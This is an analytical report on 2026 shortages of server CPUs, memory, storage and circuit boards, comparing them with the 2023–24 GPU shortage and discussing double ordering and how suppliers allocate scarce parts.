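Most public statements about a need for more CPUs come from companies that sell or design them. In November, Scott Tease of AMD said agents would be "very CPU heavy" and that customers who attached too many GPUs to one CPU had left the GPUs idle (Anthony, 2026, *Business development in the agentic AI era puts CPUs first*). Arm's chief executive made a similar case in July (Liang, 2026, *Arm CEO*). Nvidia, which mainly sells GPUs, announced a major push into CPUs in March, Gizmodo reported. The measurements by Chang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues are better evidence for the trend, but neither study supports a particular ratio of CPUs to GPUs.

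AMD has also criticized Nvidia, and to a lesser extent Arm, for presenting CPUs as designed for agents. Nvidia replied that it was "absurd" to assume it had foreseen the rise of agents while developing Vera (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume it predicted the agentic moment*). If so, Vera Rubin's ratio of one CPU to two GPUs is not an estimate of what agents need.

Nvidia's head of CPUs also expects memory bandwidth, or how fast a processor can move data to and from memory, to be critical for future agents. In the tests by Adiletta and colleagues, doubling the memory's speed changed a single agent's median time by only about 1%. But a hundred or more agents share the memory of a server CPU, so bandwidth could matter much more there. If it does, a chip with faster memory could host more agents, and buyers would need fewer chips.

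## Are server processors as scarce as GPUs were?

Server processors were probably not as scarce as GPUs had been, though Intel's customers had trouble getting them in 2026. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in September that the company could supply only about half of the processors its customers wanted. But the reported waits were shorter than the longest waits for GPUs had been, and buyers could turn to AMD, which more than doubled its server sales in a year. AI demand probably caused most of the shortage, and Intel's production problems made it worse.

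### Where the warning and the 2028 date came from

In mid-November 2026 the Russian technology site 3DNews carried a warning that CPUs could follow GPUs into shortage. By then the idea was more than a year old. SemiAccurate's *What Is Causing The Industry CPU shortage?* (2025), published in early November 2025, describes a rumor that Intel's manufacturing was causing tight CPU supply, which had started among industry executives six to eight weeks earlier. Intel had also warned that supply would stay tight into 2026. A few months later Quartz described a CPU shortage alongside the three-year-old GPU shortage.

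The claim that shortages could last until 2028 began as a remark about memory. At a Cisco conference on February 3, 2026, Tan said two large memory makers had told him to expect no relief before 2028, according to GMT Eight's *Intel CEO Chen Liwu Says Memory Makers Told Him Supply Tightness Won’t* (2026), which uses the Mandarin form of his name. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Tan's words "No relief until 2028" in a list of executives' remarks about AI capacity in general, so a reader could easily think he was also talking about processors.

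In October, Tan told a DBS bank conference in Singapore that the AI industry would be short of hardware for another two to three years, according to IT之家's *英特尔CEO陈立武：未来两到三年AI硬件将持续短缺* (2026). The shortage would then last until sometime between late 2028 and late 2029, but his forecast covered all AI hardware. When he discussed server CPUs on Intel's results call two weeks later, he mentioned only challenges in "future quarters". His longer forecast is still plausible for CPUs, because they need chip substrates, which the broker KGI expects to be scarce throughout 2028.

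### The GPU shortage of 2023–2024

GPUs ran short in 2023 mainly because the chipmaker TSMC lacked capacity for one manufacturing step, a packaging process called CoWoS. The process mounts a GPU and its HBM side by side on a thin slice of silicon, and Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, needed it. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' demand for CoWoS. He expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half.

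UBS analysts estimated that customers waited 8 to 11 months for an Nvidia H100 in late 2023 and 3 to 4 months by February 2024. In April 2023, eBay sellers were asking more than $40,000 for an H100, which retailers had offered for about $36,000. Nvidia rationed its output. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early 2024 that the company tried not to send chips to customers whose data centers weren't ready for them.

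The biggest AI companies were short of GPUs for longer. Tunguz quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying in February 2025 that the company was "out of GPUs", and Safra Catz of Oracle saying a month later that Oracle was still turning customers away or giving them later dates. By October 2025, Satya Nadella of Microsoft was worried about having chips but no finished buildings to plug them into. Graphics cards for PCs had become easier to find around the middle of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *CPUs are cool again*.

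### Waits and prices for CPUs

In February 2026 Chinese customers were waiting up to six months for some of Intel's server CPUs and 8 to 10 weeks for some AMD products, according to a Reuters report published by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Intel's longest waits were somewhat shorter than the longest GPU waits, and AMD's were shorter than even the GPU waits that remained after the worst of that shortage had passed.

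These February figures cover one country, and Intel's figure is an upper limit for particular models. They were also nine months old by November. Intel told Reuters that its stocks would be lowest in the first quarter and that supply would improve from the second. Supply did improve, but orders rose so much that nobody can tell from the February figures how long a buyer waited in the autumn.

The evidence on prices is even weaker. YK Research (2026), an anonymous investment site, reported in April that Intel had raised its server CPU prices twice, planned a third increase for May and was aiming for 30% over the year. Its sources were two social media accounts passing on inquiries among traders, so this is close to rumor. Even if it is true, CPU prices rose far less than those of server SSDs or conventional DRAM. YK Research argued that competition from AMD and from Arm-based processors kept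 Intel from charging more. If so, the CPU shortage affected buyers mostly through longer waits.

A 30% increase would also be larger than the eBay markup on an H100, but this is a weak comparison because the H100 had been on sale for only a few months and had no long-standing price to rise from.

### Intel's third quarter

Intel's October 29 results are the best public evidence that CPUs were scarce. *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that revenue from Intel's data center and AI business rose 78% from a year earlier to $7.3 billion, its fastest data center growth in 15 years. Intel credited "meaningful progress expanding supply" (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short*), but CEO Lip-Bu Tan told investors he was disappointed that the company had been unable to meet demand.

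Higher prices may explain part of the growth. If Intel's prices were the full 30% higher by the third quarter, 78% more revenue means only about 37% more processors (1.78 / 1.30 = 1.37), assuming customers bought the same mix of models. If prices hardly changed, nearly all of the growth came from selling more processors or more expensive models.

Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, lists the three problems that Tan said were holding back supply.

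The first was yield and cycle time on Intel 3, the manufacturing process for many of its current Xeon server processors. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 100 processors, raising the number that work from 60 to 70 gives Intel 17% more processors from the same wafers. Cycle time is how long a wafer spends in the factory. A factory with 12,000 wafers in progress and a 12-week cycle finishes 1,000 wafers a week. With a 10-week cycle and the same number in progress, it would finish 1,200. Tan said Intel 3 was improving but that he was "demanding significant execution." No other company has this problem, and Intel can fix it without waiting for a supplier.

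The second was an industry-wide shortage of advanced organic substrates. Intel's newest Xeons, the Xeon 6 and 6+, consist of several pieces of silicon connected by EMIB, a technology that puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate and makes it harder to manufacture. Intel is competing for these substrates with AI chip makers, whose packages are larger and use more of the same scarce glass cloth.

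The third was an explosion in October that killed two workers and shut Intel's factory in Israel, which makes older server CPUs on a 10-nanometer process. Intel expected to lose about $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter and perhaps as much again in the first quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔盘后暴跌21%* (2026). The factory had been closed for about two weeks and was due to restart within days, but a power cut usually ruins the wafers in progress, and each wafer takes about three months to process. A wafer that had just entered the factory in October would have produced processors for sale in January at the earliest, and a replacement started in November would be ready in February.

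The accident happened after Intel's third quarter ended on September 26, so it can't be why Intel failed to meet demand that quarter. Its effect on the fourth quarter will be modest, since $300 million is about 4% of Intel's quarterly data center revenue.

Intel raised $20 billion by selling shares in August and is spending some of it on more manufacturing capacity. It expected to invest about $20 billion in buildings and equipment in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, 凤凰网 reported. In another unconfirmed report, YK Research wrote in April that yields were also poor on 18A, the newer process for Intel's largest server CPUs, and that mass production might slip to 2027.

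### What "about half" meant

Tan made his remark about meeting half of demand at a conference that the software company Splunk held in Denver in September 2026. Insider Monkey's *Intel (INTC) Can Fill Only Half its CPU Orders* paraphrases it in two ways. The article's summary refers to half of customer demand, while the headline refers to half of Intel's orders. These amounts can differ because a customer can want processors without having ordered them. Both versions cover processors in general, so the share for server CPUs could be higher or lower.

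If Intel's $7.3 billion of data center revenue covered half of what customers wanted, they wanted about $14.6 billion worth, or 3.6 times the roughly $4.1 billion Intel sold a year earlier. Intel was already short of processors then, so demand grew by less than that. The figure is still suspiciously large next to AMD's server sales, which roughly doubled.

Double ordering, including second orders placed with AMD, could explain some of the difference. Tan may also have been giving a round number to a friendly audience. Insider Monkey reported that Intel was asking customers to pay its suppliers in advance, a request that is easier to make when customers expect a long shortage.

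Liu's 80% figure from 2023 referred to only one packaging step, so it doesn't show that CPUs were scarcer in 2026 than GPUs had been. Nvidia's customers probably received much less than 80% of what they wanted, because their orders included duplicates too.

### AMD, Arm and TSMC

AMD's data center revenue rose 97% to a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). That figure includes GPUs, but chief executive Lisa Su said server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled. AMD forecast $17 billion in total revenue for the fourth quarter, which would put it ahead of Intel for the first time (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*).

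AMD had expected server growth of just over 80%. It probably couldn't have beaten that forecast by so much with a fixed supply, unless it raised prices or had forecast very cautiously. But fast growth doesn't rule out a shortage. Nvidia's data center revenue nearly quadrupled in the year to October 2023, when its customers were waiting many months for chips.

An analyst asked Su whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components. According to Kovar, she replied that AMD was working with its suppliers to secure enough wafers, substrates, packaging and memory, and saw a good opportunity to increase supply. She didn't admit to a shortage or give a figure for unmet demand, but if AMD had plenty of parts, she probably would have said that it did.

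AMD may be able to keep growing. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that AMD thought server CPU revenue could double in 2027. The first of its next-generation processors, called Venice, shipped in the third quarter, and server makers had committed to more than 240 designs that use them.

Arm, which for most of its history licensed designs to other chip companies, now also sells a finished data center processor, the AGI CPU. Demand for it had passed $2 billion by August, according to *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion* (Wang, 2026), but Arm had to compete for the wafers and memory to build it. Two billion dollars is less than a third of Intel's quarterly data center revenue, so Arm's chip couldn't replace much of Intel's missing supply even if Arm met all that demand at once.

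Buyers can choose among several brands of server CPU, but many depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC. AMD, Arm and Nvidia compete for its most advanced wafers, as do Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the CPUs they design themselves, YK Research noted. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* calls TSMC's N3 process capacity one of the biggest limits on AI construction, and possibly the biggest. If TSMC makes more CPUs on these wafers, it has less capacity for GPUs and phone chips.

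This could make the CPU shortage last longer than the GPU shortage did, even if it never becomes as severe. TSMC relieved the GPU shortage partly by adding packaging lines, which took about a year and a half. A new wafer factory takes longer to build, and new substrate plants have to wait for equipment and glass cloth.

### Commitments and alternatives

In April 2026 Intel was considering long-term agreements with customers, according to Tom's Hardware. By July, Intel and AMD were pressing Chinese companies to sign such agreements, Hsiao reported. Hsiao didn't give the prices, quantities or penalties, so it isn't clear how much risk the buyers accepted. Chinese companies may also have had less bargaining power than American ones, since they couldn't freely buy Nvidia's systems, which come with CPUs.

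Other buyers hardly noticed a shortage. A senior executive at an American company that builds systems with Intel parts told Martin that he hadn't seen the kind of shortage Intel was reporting. He suspected that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had received enough CPUs for the businesses he serves, whose needs are fairly predictable. He said large cloud companies would take everything Intel had and ask for more. His customers were also not yet building data centers for AI agents.

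He is one anonymous executive, but he had little reason to play down a shortage he could have blamed for late deliveries. His account suggests that Intel's unmet demand came mostly from a few very large customers. In the GPU shortage, by contrast, smaller companies often couldn't get the leading chip at any reasonable price.

CPU buyers can also change suppliers more easily than GPU buyers could in 2023. Intel and AMD processors run the same programs, although they need different circuit boards. Existing programs usually need a new version to run on Arm processors, but a large cloud company can produce one for its own software. In 2023 most AI software depended on Nvidia's programming tools, and moving it to another company's GPU could take months. A company short of CPUs can keep old servers running, or let more agents share the cores it has, as Li and colleagues did with TideSand.

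| Measure | Leading GPUs, 2023–2024 | Server CPUs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported waits | 8–11 months in late 2023, 3–4 months by February 2024 (UBS) | Up to six months for Intel and 8–10 weeks for AMD, in China in February (RTÉ) |
| Prices | eBay sellers asked about 11% more than retailers | Intel aimed for a 30% rise over the year, unconfirmed (YK Research) |
| Demand met | About 80% for packaging (TSMC) | About half at Intel (Insider Monkey); no figure from AMD |
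| Main bottleneck | Packaging at TSMC | Substrates, TSMC wafers and yields at Intel |
| Alternatives | Few, and slow to adopt | AMD, Arm-based CPUs and older servers |

### AI demand or Intel's own trouble?

CPU makers had prepared for much slower growth. In November 2025 AMD expected the server CPU market to grow 18% a year, and by May 2026 it had raised that to more than 35%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says CPUs Will Match GPUs 1-to-1* (2026). It also raised its forecast for the market in 2030 from about $60 billion to more than $120 billion. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* attributes the change to AI agents. AMD's server CPU sales grew even faster, by more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026 and more than 100% in the third.

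A forecasting error of that size can cause a severe shortage even when factories run normally. Suppose a company sold 100 processors last year and prepares to sell 118 this year. If customers order 200, it can fill only 59% of the orders, which is not far from Tan's "about half".

A comparison with AMD gives a rough idea of how much Intel's own problems added to its shortage. If Intel's data center revenue had doubled, as AMD's server sales did, it would have reached $8.2 billion in the third quarter, $0.9 billion more than the actual figure. That difference is about an eighth of the $7.3 billion of unmet demand that Tan's remark implies. If half of the unmet demand were duplicate orders, Intel's problems would account for about a quarter of the rest.

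The $0.9 billion estimate could be too high or too low. Some of AMD's growth came from customers who couldn't get Intel's processors or preferred AMD's, which makes Intel's loss look larger than it was. But Intel might have grown faster than AMD if its factories had run well, because it makes most of its own chips and depends less on TSMC. Substrates are hard to assign to either cause, because AI chips made them scarce but Intel chose a packaging technology that needs especially complicated ones.

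Intel was probably responsible for more of the shortage in autumn 2025, when the first rumors pointed to its manufacturing and AMD still expected modest growth. Its share could shrink further in 2027 if Intel 3 yields keep improving. Supply would then depend mainly on how many substrates and TSMC wafers the CPU makers can get, and AMD needs a lot more of both to double its server sales again.

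## How does a shortage of one part affect the others?

The construction of AI data centers caused several separate shortages in 2026. By late November, flash was getting cheaper, while server DRAM was still scarce and some circuit board buyers faced waits of many months. TrendForce had considered such a split in a July report on tight DRAM and an oversupply of flash in 2027.

A shortage of one part can affect others in four ways. It can leave servers unfinished, which reduces demand for their other parts until the missing one arrives. Makers of different parts may compete for the same materials. Buyers can switch to a substitute and make that scarce too, or order more than they need because they expect rationing.

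### Parts that go into the same server

Suppose a cloud company wants 1,000 servers every quarter, and each server needs a main board and a set of memory sticks. The company orders all the parts, but only 700 boards arrive. It builds 700 servers and puts the other 300 sets of memory into storage. If it expects another 700 boards next quarter, it needs to buy only 400 sets of memory. In the third quarter the board maker catches up, delivering 1,000 new boards and the 600 it owes.

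| Quarter | Boards delivered | Sets of memory bought | Sets left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 700 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Second | 700 | 400 | 0 |
| Third | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

Memory orders fall by 60% and then quadruple, although the company wanted 1,000 servers in every quarter.

In the second quarter of 2026, a shortage of server CPUs slowed assembly, and unused DRAM piled up at American cloud companies, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Buyers were also stockpiling server SSDs, DRAMeXchange reported. By October, 蘇 reported, CPUs were easier to get and cloud companies and server makers were ordering more memory to go with them, so the easing of the CPU shortage made the DRAM shortage worse.

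The unused DRAM didn't bring prices down, though. Unlike the company in the example, the cloud companies kept buying because they expected even less DRAM to be available in 2027. TrendForce forecast that server DRAM contract prices would rise 13–18% in the third quarter. The example fits flash better, since Chinese cloud companies that were short of GPUs cut their SSD orders.

A shortage of memory may delay servers in 2027. In July TrendForce estimated that the supply of server memory modules (RDIMMs), measured in bits, would grow by 15–20% in 2027, far less than CPU shipments. If CPU shipments grew by 40%, for example, either the average server CPU would have about 16% less memory or some CPUs would sit in storage.

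Buyers can partly adjust to a memory shortage by putting less memory in each server. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* describes processors and memory as perfect complements, meaning that each is useless without the other, but the ratio between them can vary. During 2026 some buyers switched from memory sticks of 96 and 128 GB to sticks of 32 and 64 GB. A server with 16 sticks has 1,536 GB of memory with 96 GB sticks and 1,024 GB with 64 GB sticks, so the same amount of DRAM can equip 50% more servers. Memory makers shifted toward the smaller sticks but still couldn't match what customers wanted, according to 蘇.

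A shortage of a cheap part can also delay an expensive machine, which helps explain why buyers accept steep price increases. If a server lacks only a $500 board and its other parts cost $30,000, paying double for the board adds less than 2% to the total cost.

### Products that need the same materials

Circuit boards and chip substrates use the same limited supply of glass cloth, so orders for AI chips can delay Intel server CPUs. A DRAM shortage can also delay SSDs, because they contain DRAM.

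Flash can't overwrite data in place, so an SSD keeps moving data and needs a table of where everything is. Most server SSDs hold this table in DRAM. At 4 bytes for every 4,096 bytes of data, the table takes about 1 GB per terabyte, or 30 GB in a 30 TB drive. Some large QLC drives track data in bigger pieces, which shrinks the table but makes small writes less efficient.

In July 2026 a lack of DRAM was limiting the supply of small, fast server SSDs, DRAMeXchange reported. The server SSD shortage was also raising contract prices for an older DRAM chip, the 8-gigabit DDR4, according to *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026). Televisions and home network equipment also use older DRAM, so a router maker could end up paying more for memory because AI companies needed storage. By October SSD makers were the main source of new demand for older DRAM because they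 expected to sell more QLC drives, and the largest DRAM makers were still cutting production, 蘇 wrote.

In its July 22 bulletin, TrendForce also expected HBM and SOCAMM, a compact memory module for AI servers, to take a growing share of DRAM makers' wafers in 2027, leaving less for RDIMMs.

Weak demand in one market can free supply for another. Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, told a UBS conference that PC unit sales would fall in 2027 and that this would "free up more memory for server", according to TechPowerUp's *AMD CTO Calls Weaker PC Demand Good News for Server Memory Supply*, published on December 3.

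Servers would probably gain little if PC makers bought less DRAM. If PCs use 15% of the world's DRAM and PC makers buy 10% less, that frees 1.5% of all DRAM. HBM and RDIMMs made up 51% of DRAM output in 2026 by TrendForce's estimate, so even if servers got all of the freed memory, their supply would grow by only about 3%. PC makers may not cut their purchases that much. 蘇 reported that in October they were still buying eagerly despite poor laptop sales, because they expected DRAM to stay scarce in 2027.

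Papermaster blamed the fall in PC sales on the memory shortage. If he is right, expensive memory is pushing PC buyers out of the market, and the supply they would have used is going to server buyers. AMD gains from that shift because it earns more from data centers than from PCs and gaming. TechPowerUp put its third-quarter PC and gaming revenue at $3.7 billion, which was less than half its data center revenue.

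### From hard disks to SSDs and back

Hard disks cost much less per terabyte than SSDs, but they were scarce in late 2025, so buyers turned to SSDs. TrendForce's *2026 Memory Price Forecast* gives this shift as one reason for rising flash prices. By mid-2026 SSDs had become so expensive that some companies were switching back to hard disks, according to 快科技's *SSD太贵换回HDD* (2026). In October, *Toshiba is chasing a bigger slice of the AI storage boom* (Udinmwen, 2026) also attributed AI companies' choice of hard disks to the price gap.

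| Contract price of a 1 TB hard disk | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-inch, for desktop PCs and security cameras | $58.90, up 10% | $67.70, up 15% |
| 2.5-inch, for laptops | $55.60, up 10% | $61.20, up 10% |

Both summer figures come from Nikkei, as reported by 快科技. Hard disk prices had risen for six quarters in a row, but by only 1–4% a quarter before April. Compounded, the quarterly increases make the 3.5-inch disk 29–37% more expensive than a year earlier. The price of a 256 GB SSD quadrupled over the same year, so SSD storage went from about 2.5 times the price of hard disk storage per terabyte to nearly 8 times.

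The gap was wider for servers. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* puts the price of a 30 TB server SSD at $22,600, which implies that the same hard disk capacity cost about $1,200. In September, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that SSDs and hard disks had both doubled in price. Contract prices show a much smaller increase for hard disks, perhaps because Shanklin's figure refers to retail prices or larger disks.

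Buyers switching from SSDs caused only part of the increase. Chinese companies were also buying more small disks for school computers and security cameras. Disk makers were giving priority to large disks for data centers, which left too few ordinary ones, according to TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026). 快科技 reported that Seagate planned to stop making some 1 TB and 2 TB models.

Hard disks can replace SSDs only for some uses. To read a piece of data, a disk has to move an arm and wait for the platter to turn, so it manages only about a hundred scattered reads a second, compared with hundreds of thousands for a server SSD. Disks can hold archives and copies of training data, but they are too slow for a search database that must return results immediately.

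Hard disks were also scarce. According to 快科技, the large cloud companies were buying about 60% of data-center disks by mid-2026 and still couldn't get all they wanted. Tom's Hardware reported that supply had sold out through 2027. A company that switches from SSDs to hard disks therefore mostly takes them from another buyer. If flash keeps getting cheaper, some of this demand will probably return to SSDs.

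Other substitutes have similar limits. PC brands were considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, just as its makers were phasing it out, 蘇 wrote. High prices were also pushing customers to reuse DRAM from old data centers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*. This reuse at least adds to the total supply.

### Why buyers order more than they need

A buyer who needs 100 units and expects the maker to fill half of every order will order 200. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analyzes this as a game among buyers competing for a rationed product.

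Suppose companies A and B each need 100 units, and the maker has 150 and shares them out in proportion to the orders:

| A orders | B orders | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 200 | 75 | 75 |

If only A doubles its order, it gets everything it needs and B loses a third of its share. B therefore doubles its order too, which returns both to their original shares. But the maker now has orders for 400 units and seems to be 250 short, when the real shortage is 50. If it raises output to 200, both buyers get what they need and cancel the other half of their orders, even though their needs haven't changed.

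The distortion can grow along the supply chain. If server makers order 20% more boards than they need, and board makers then add 20% to their laminate orders and laminate makers add 20% to their glass-cloth orders, the cloth maker gets orders for 73% more cloth than the servers require. Lee and colleagues call this the bullwhip effect. They also trace it to changing prices, ordering in large batches, and companies revising their demand forecasts based on the orders they receive.

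*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a shorter article by the same three researchers, argues that the effect comes from rational decisions rather than buyers' mistakes. If so, the Global Electronics Association's advice to avoid double ordering is unlikely to work on its own, because a company will get fewer parts if it follows the advice and its competitors don't. Suppliers can do more by rationing according to past purchases instead of current orders, or by charging for cancellations.

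Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect is real but not always large. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,370 days of transactions between one supplier and 73 stores. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to stock up, which raised the study's measures of the bullwhip effect by 6–19%. A cloud company has more to lose from a missing part than a shop does, so it may overorder more, but negotiating directly with suppliers and often having to commit money may limit this.

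*When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) describes a closer precedent, the processor shortage of 1995. Intel and AMD had to ration their chips, and computer companies placed multiple orders to improve their chances of getting them.

### The glut after the 2021 shortage

The last big chip shortage ended in a glut. In 2021, people working and studying from home were buying more electronics, and carmakers wanted back the chips they had stopped ordering at the start of the pandemic. Many customers ordered extra chips and stockpiled them. When PC and phone sales fell in 2022, they used those stocks instead of buying more. By the first quarter of 2023, there were 31 weeks of memory in inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Conditions returned to normal by 2024.

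Double ordering probably contributed to the glut, but this history can't show how much. A fall in PC and phone sales would have left memory makers with unsold chips even if every earlier order had been genuine. Some of the stock, like the unused DRAM of 2026, may also have been unusable until other parts arrived.

The glut also helped cause the next shortage. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023 and cut production. They remained wary of investing too much and causing another collapse, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

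### Did buyers double order in 2026?

Some buyers almost certainly ordered more than they needed. The most direct evidence is that TrendForce named double ordering as one cause of the jump in server SSD prices in the first quarter. CIGI describes reports of hoarding by street traders and major manufacturers, from Shenzhen to California. Counterpoint Research's mention of a "double ordering scramble in servers" is weaker evidence because it was a warning rather than an observation.

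Stockpiling is more common in the reports than duplicate orders. TrendForce noted that even buyers who had secured enough DRAM for the second half of 2026 had reason to stock up for 2027. They will presumably use that memory, so the extra orders bring purchases forward rather than adding false demand as duplicate orders do. Orders can still drop sharply once warehouses are full, as Chinese orders for server SSDs did in the fourth quarter.

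Long-term agreements should discourage duplicate orders, at least where the buyer has to pay in advance. When Chinese buyers cut their DRAM orders, American companies quickly bought the memory that became available, which also suggests that much of the demand was real. But some of those companies may have been stockpiling too.

Even a modest share of duplicate orders would make the shortage look much worse than it is. Suppose memory makers can supply 100 units and have orders for 140, so they appear to be 29% short. If a fifth of the orders are duplicates, buyers want only 112 units and the real shortage is 11%. Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. If supply in this example grew by as much, to 150 units, buyers' needs would have to grow by 34% to use it all, compared with 7% if all 140 orders were genuine.

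### Do memory makers talk up the shortage?

In September 2026, Jason Chen, chairman and chief executive of the PC maker Acer, accused memory makers of predicting a long shortage to keep their profit margins high for as long as possible (Morales, 2026, *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears*). Micron's chief executive had predicted that the shortage would continue beyond 2027, and SK Hynix's chief executive had predicted that supply would stay tight through 2030. The chairman of Adata, which makes memory modules, expected high prices for another decade, according to TechSpot's *Acer CEO says PC prices could fall by 2027*.

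Acer's Jason Chen called a shortage lasting until 2030 "impossible" and said there was plenty of DDR4 and DDR5, according to TechRadar's *'It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030'*. He told DIGITIMES that only high-end DDR5 was tight and that CPUs were no longer short. The DIGITIMES article, *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says* (Lee, 2026), also reported his view that some suppliers' price increases were hard to justify. TechSpot compared his accusation with the makers' earlier forecasts but reported no reply from them.

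Memory makers have a motive to predict a long shortage, because customers who fear one are more willing to sign long-term agreements. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* points out that chip suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage. The research firm IDC (2026) attributes part of it to makers deliberately limiting output to put profitability ahead of volume. In July, a DIGITIMES headline reported a US lawsuit accusing DRAM makers of price fixing over their shift to HBM. That accusation is unproven, and each company could have made the same decision on its own. Even if makers are limiting output, their forecasts of how long supply will stay tight could be honest.

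Chen has a reason to play down the shortage, because Acer buys memory and wants lower prices. He was also describing the PC market, where supply could be adequate while server buyers ran short. But PC makers were eager to buy more memory a few weeks later, which casts doubt on his claim that ordinary memory was plentiful.

Chen may be closer to the truth on timing than the makers. He expected PC prices to peak in the first half of 2027 and then fall, partly because of cheaper memory from Chinese makers such as CXMT. TrendForce's base case is that DRAM contract prices will first fall in early 2028, later than Chen's date for PCs but well before 2030. The makers would also take a risk by exaggerating, because it encourages double ordering and gives competitors a reason to build factories. Howell (2026) had already warned of possible overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* in September.

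## Who gets the scarce parts, and who goes without?

Large cloud companies mostly get scarce parts first, because they order early, commit years ahead and buy the products that earn suppliers the most. PC makers were struggling to secure circuit boards for 2027 even after their shipments had fallen by a fifth. Outside computing, the clearest announced loss is at Canon, which expects production delays to reduce its medical business's sales by about ¥90 billion ($580 million) in 2026, though scarce boards and components explain only about half of that. Car and industrial companies have reported difficulties, but so far mostly through a trade body that gave no figures for lost sales.

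### How suppliers choose their customers

A board maker short of laminate earns the most by making the boards with the highest profit per sheet. Didrik Bech of the board supplier Confidee told Evertiq in July that advanced boards need about four times as much raw material as standard ones and are much more profitable. Suppose the maker uses one sheet for a standard board and makes $5 in profit, but uses four sheets for an AI server board and makes $60. The AI board earns $15 a sheet, so a buyer of standard boards would have to pay $10 more per board for the maker to earn as much from each sheet.

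Many PC makers could afford an extra $10, but paying it may not get them any boards. The board makers that in4ma described in July were dropping standard boards altogether, and a factory that has switched its lines to AI boards can't easily switch back for one customer. Board makers also have little reason to build new lines for simple boards. Yole expects the market for boards with four to six layers to grow by only 2.3% a year through 2031, Evertiq reported. AI-grade boards and materials already make up about 30% of the market, and Yole expects them to make up more than half by then.

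Customers with long-term agreements come next in line, ahead of those who buy as needed. The Global Electronics Association says large cloud companies are reserving the available supply of boards, which pushes car, industrial, medical and defense customers to the back of the queue. Buyers without an agreement may not know the price when they order. Bech said a customer ordering in July for delivery in 2027 couldn't get a fixed price because the factory learned the cost of its material only when the material arrived.

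Large customers also have an advantage because suppliers plan around their forecasts. That may be how server makers such as Dell got enough Intel processors for ordinary business customers. But a company that buys heavily in one market can still run short in another, and TechRadar listed Dell among the PC makers struggling to get boards for 2027.

Buyers can also improve their place in line by giving suppliers money in advance. Intel has asked customers to pay its suppliers this way, and Amazon went further by buying shares in Gold Circuit Electronics, a Taiwanese board maker. In September 2026, Amazon bought 1,856,308 shares at NT$856 each, or NT$1.59 billion (about $48 million), according to *金像電私募名單赫見「貝佐斯」！亞馬遜砸近16億元入股 79億擴產同步啟動* (黃, 2026). The price was 20% below the recent market average, the largest discount Gold Circuit's shareholders had allowed. The company was starting a NT$7.9 billion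 expansion at the same time.

Amazon's payment would cover only a fifth of that expansion, so Gold Circuit probably wanted a closer tie to Amazon more than the cash. Focus Taiwan's *Amazon taking part in Taiwan PCB maker's private placement* (2026) describes Amazon as a strategic investor, meaning a shareholder that also wants a business relationship. Owning shares doesn't entitle Amazon to any boards, but it gives Gold Circuit a reason to favor Amazon if it has to choose between customers.

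### Fewer PCs, and still too few boards

PC makers shipped 62.7 million machines in the third quarter of 2026, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Counterpoint Research put the fall at 21% and expected it to deepen to 27% in the fourth quarter (Kang, *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Two of the largest brands did worse than the market as a whole, with HP's shipments falling 30.9% and Dell's 25% on IDC's figures.

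Shipments fell faster than sales to users because distributors and shops had stocked up before prices rose. For example, shops that normally sell 100 PCs a quarter might buy 110 in the second quarter but sell only 95, leaving 15 extra. If they sell 90 in the third quarter and use up those 15, they need to buy only 75. Shipments are then 25% below normal, although sales are only 10% below.

IDC gave this early buying as a main reason for the weak third quarter, along with limited supply, high prices and a worsening economy. The fall also looks larger because many companies were replacing PCs in 2025 to run Windows 11. Those replacements were ending by autumn 2026, according to *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026). AI's demand for parts therefore caused some of the 20.1% fall, but IDC's figures aren't enough to determine how much.

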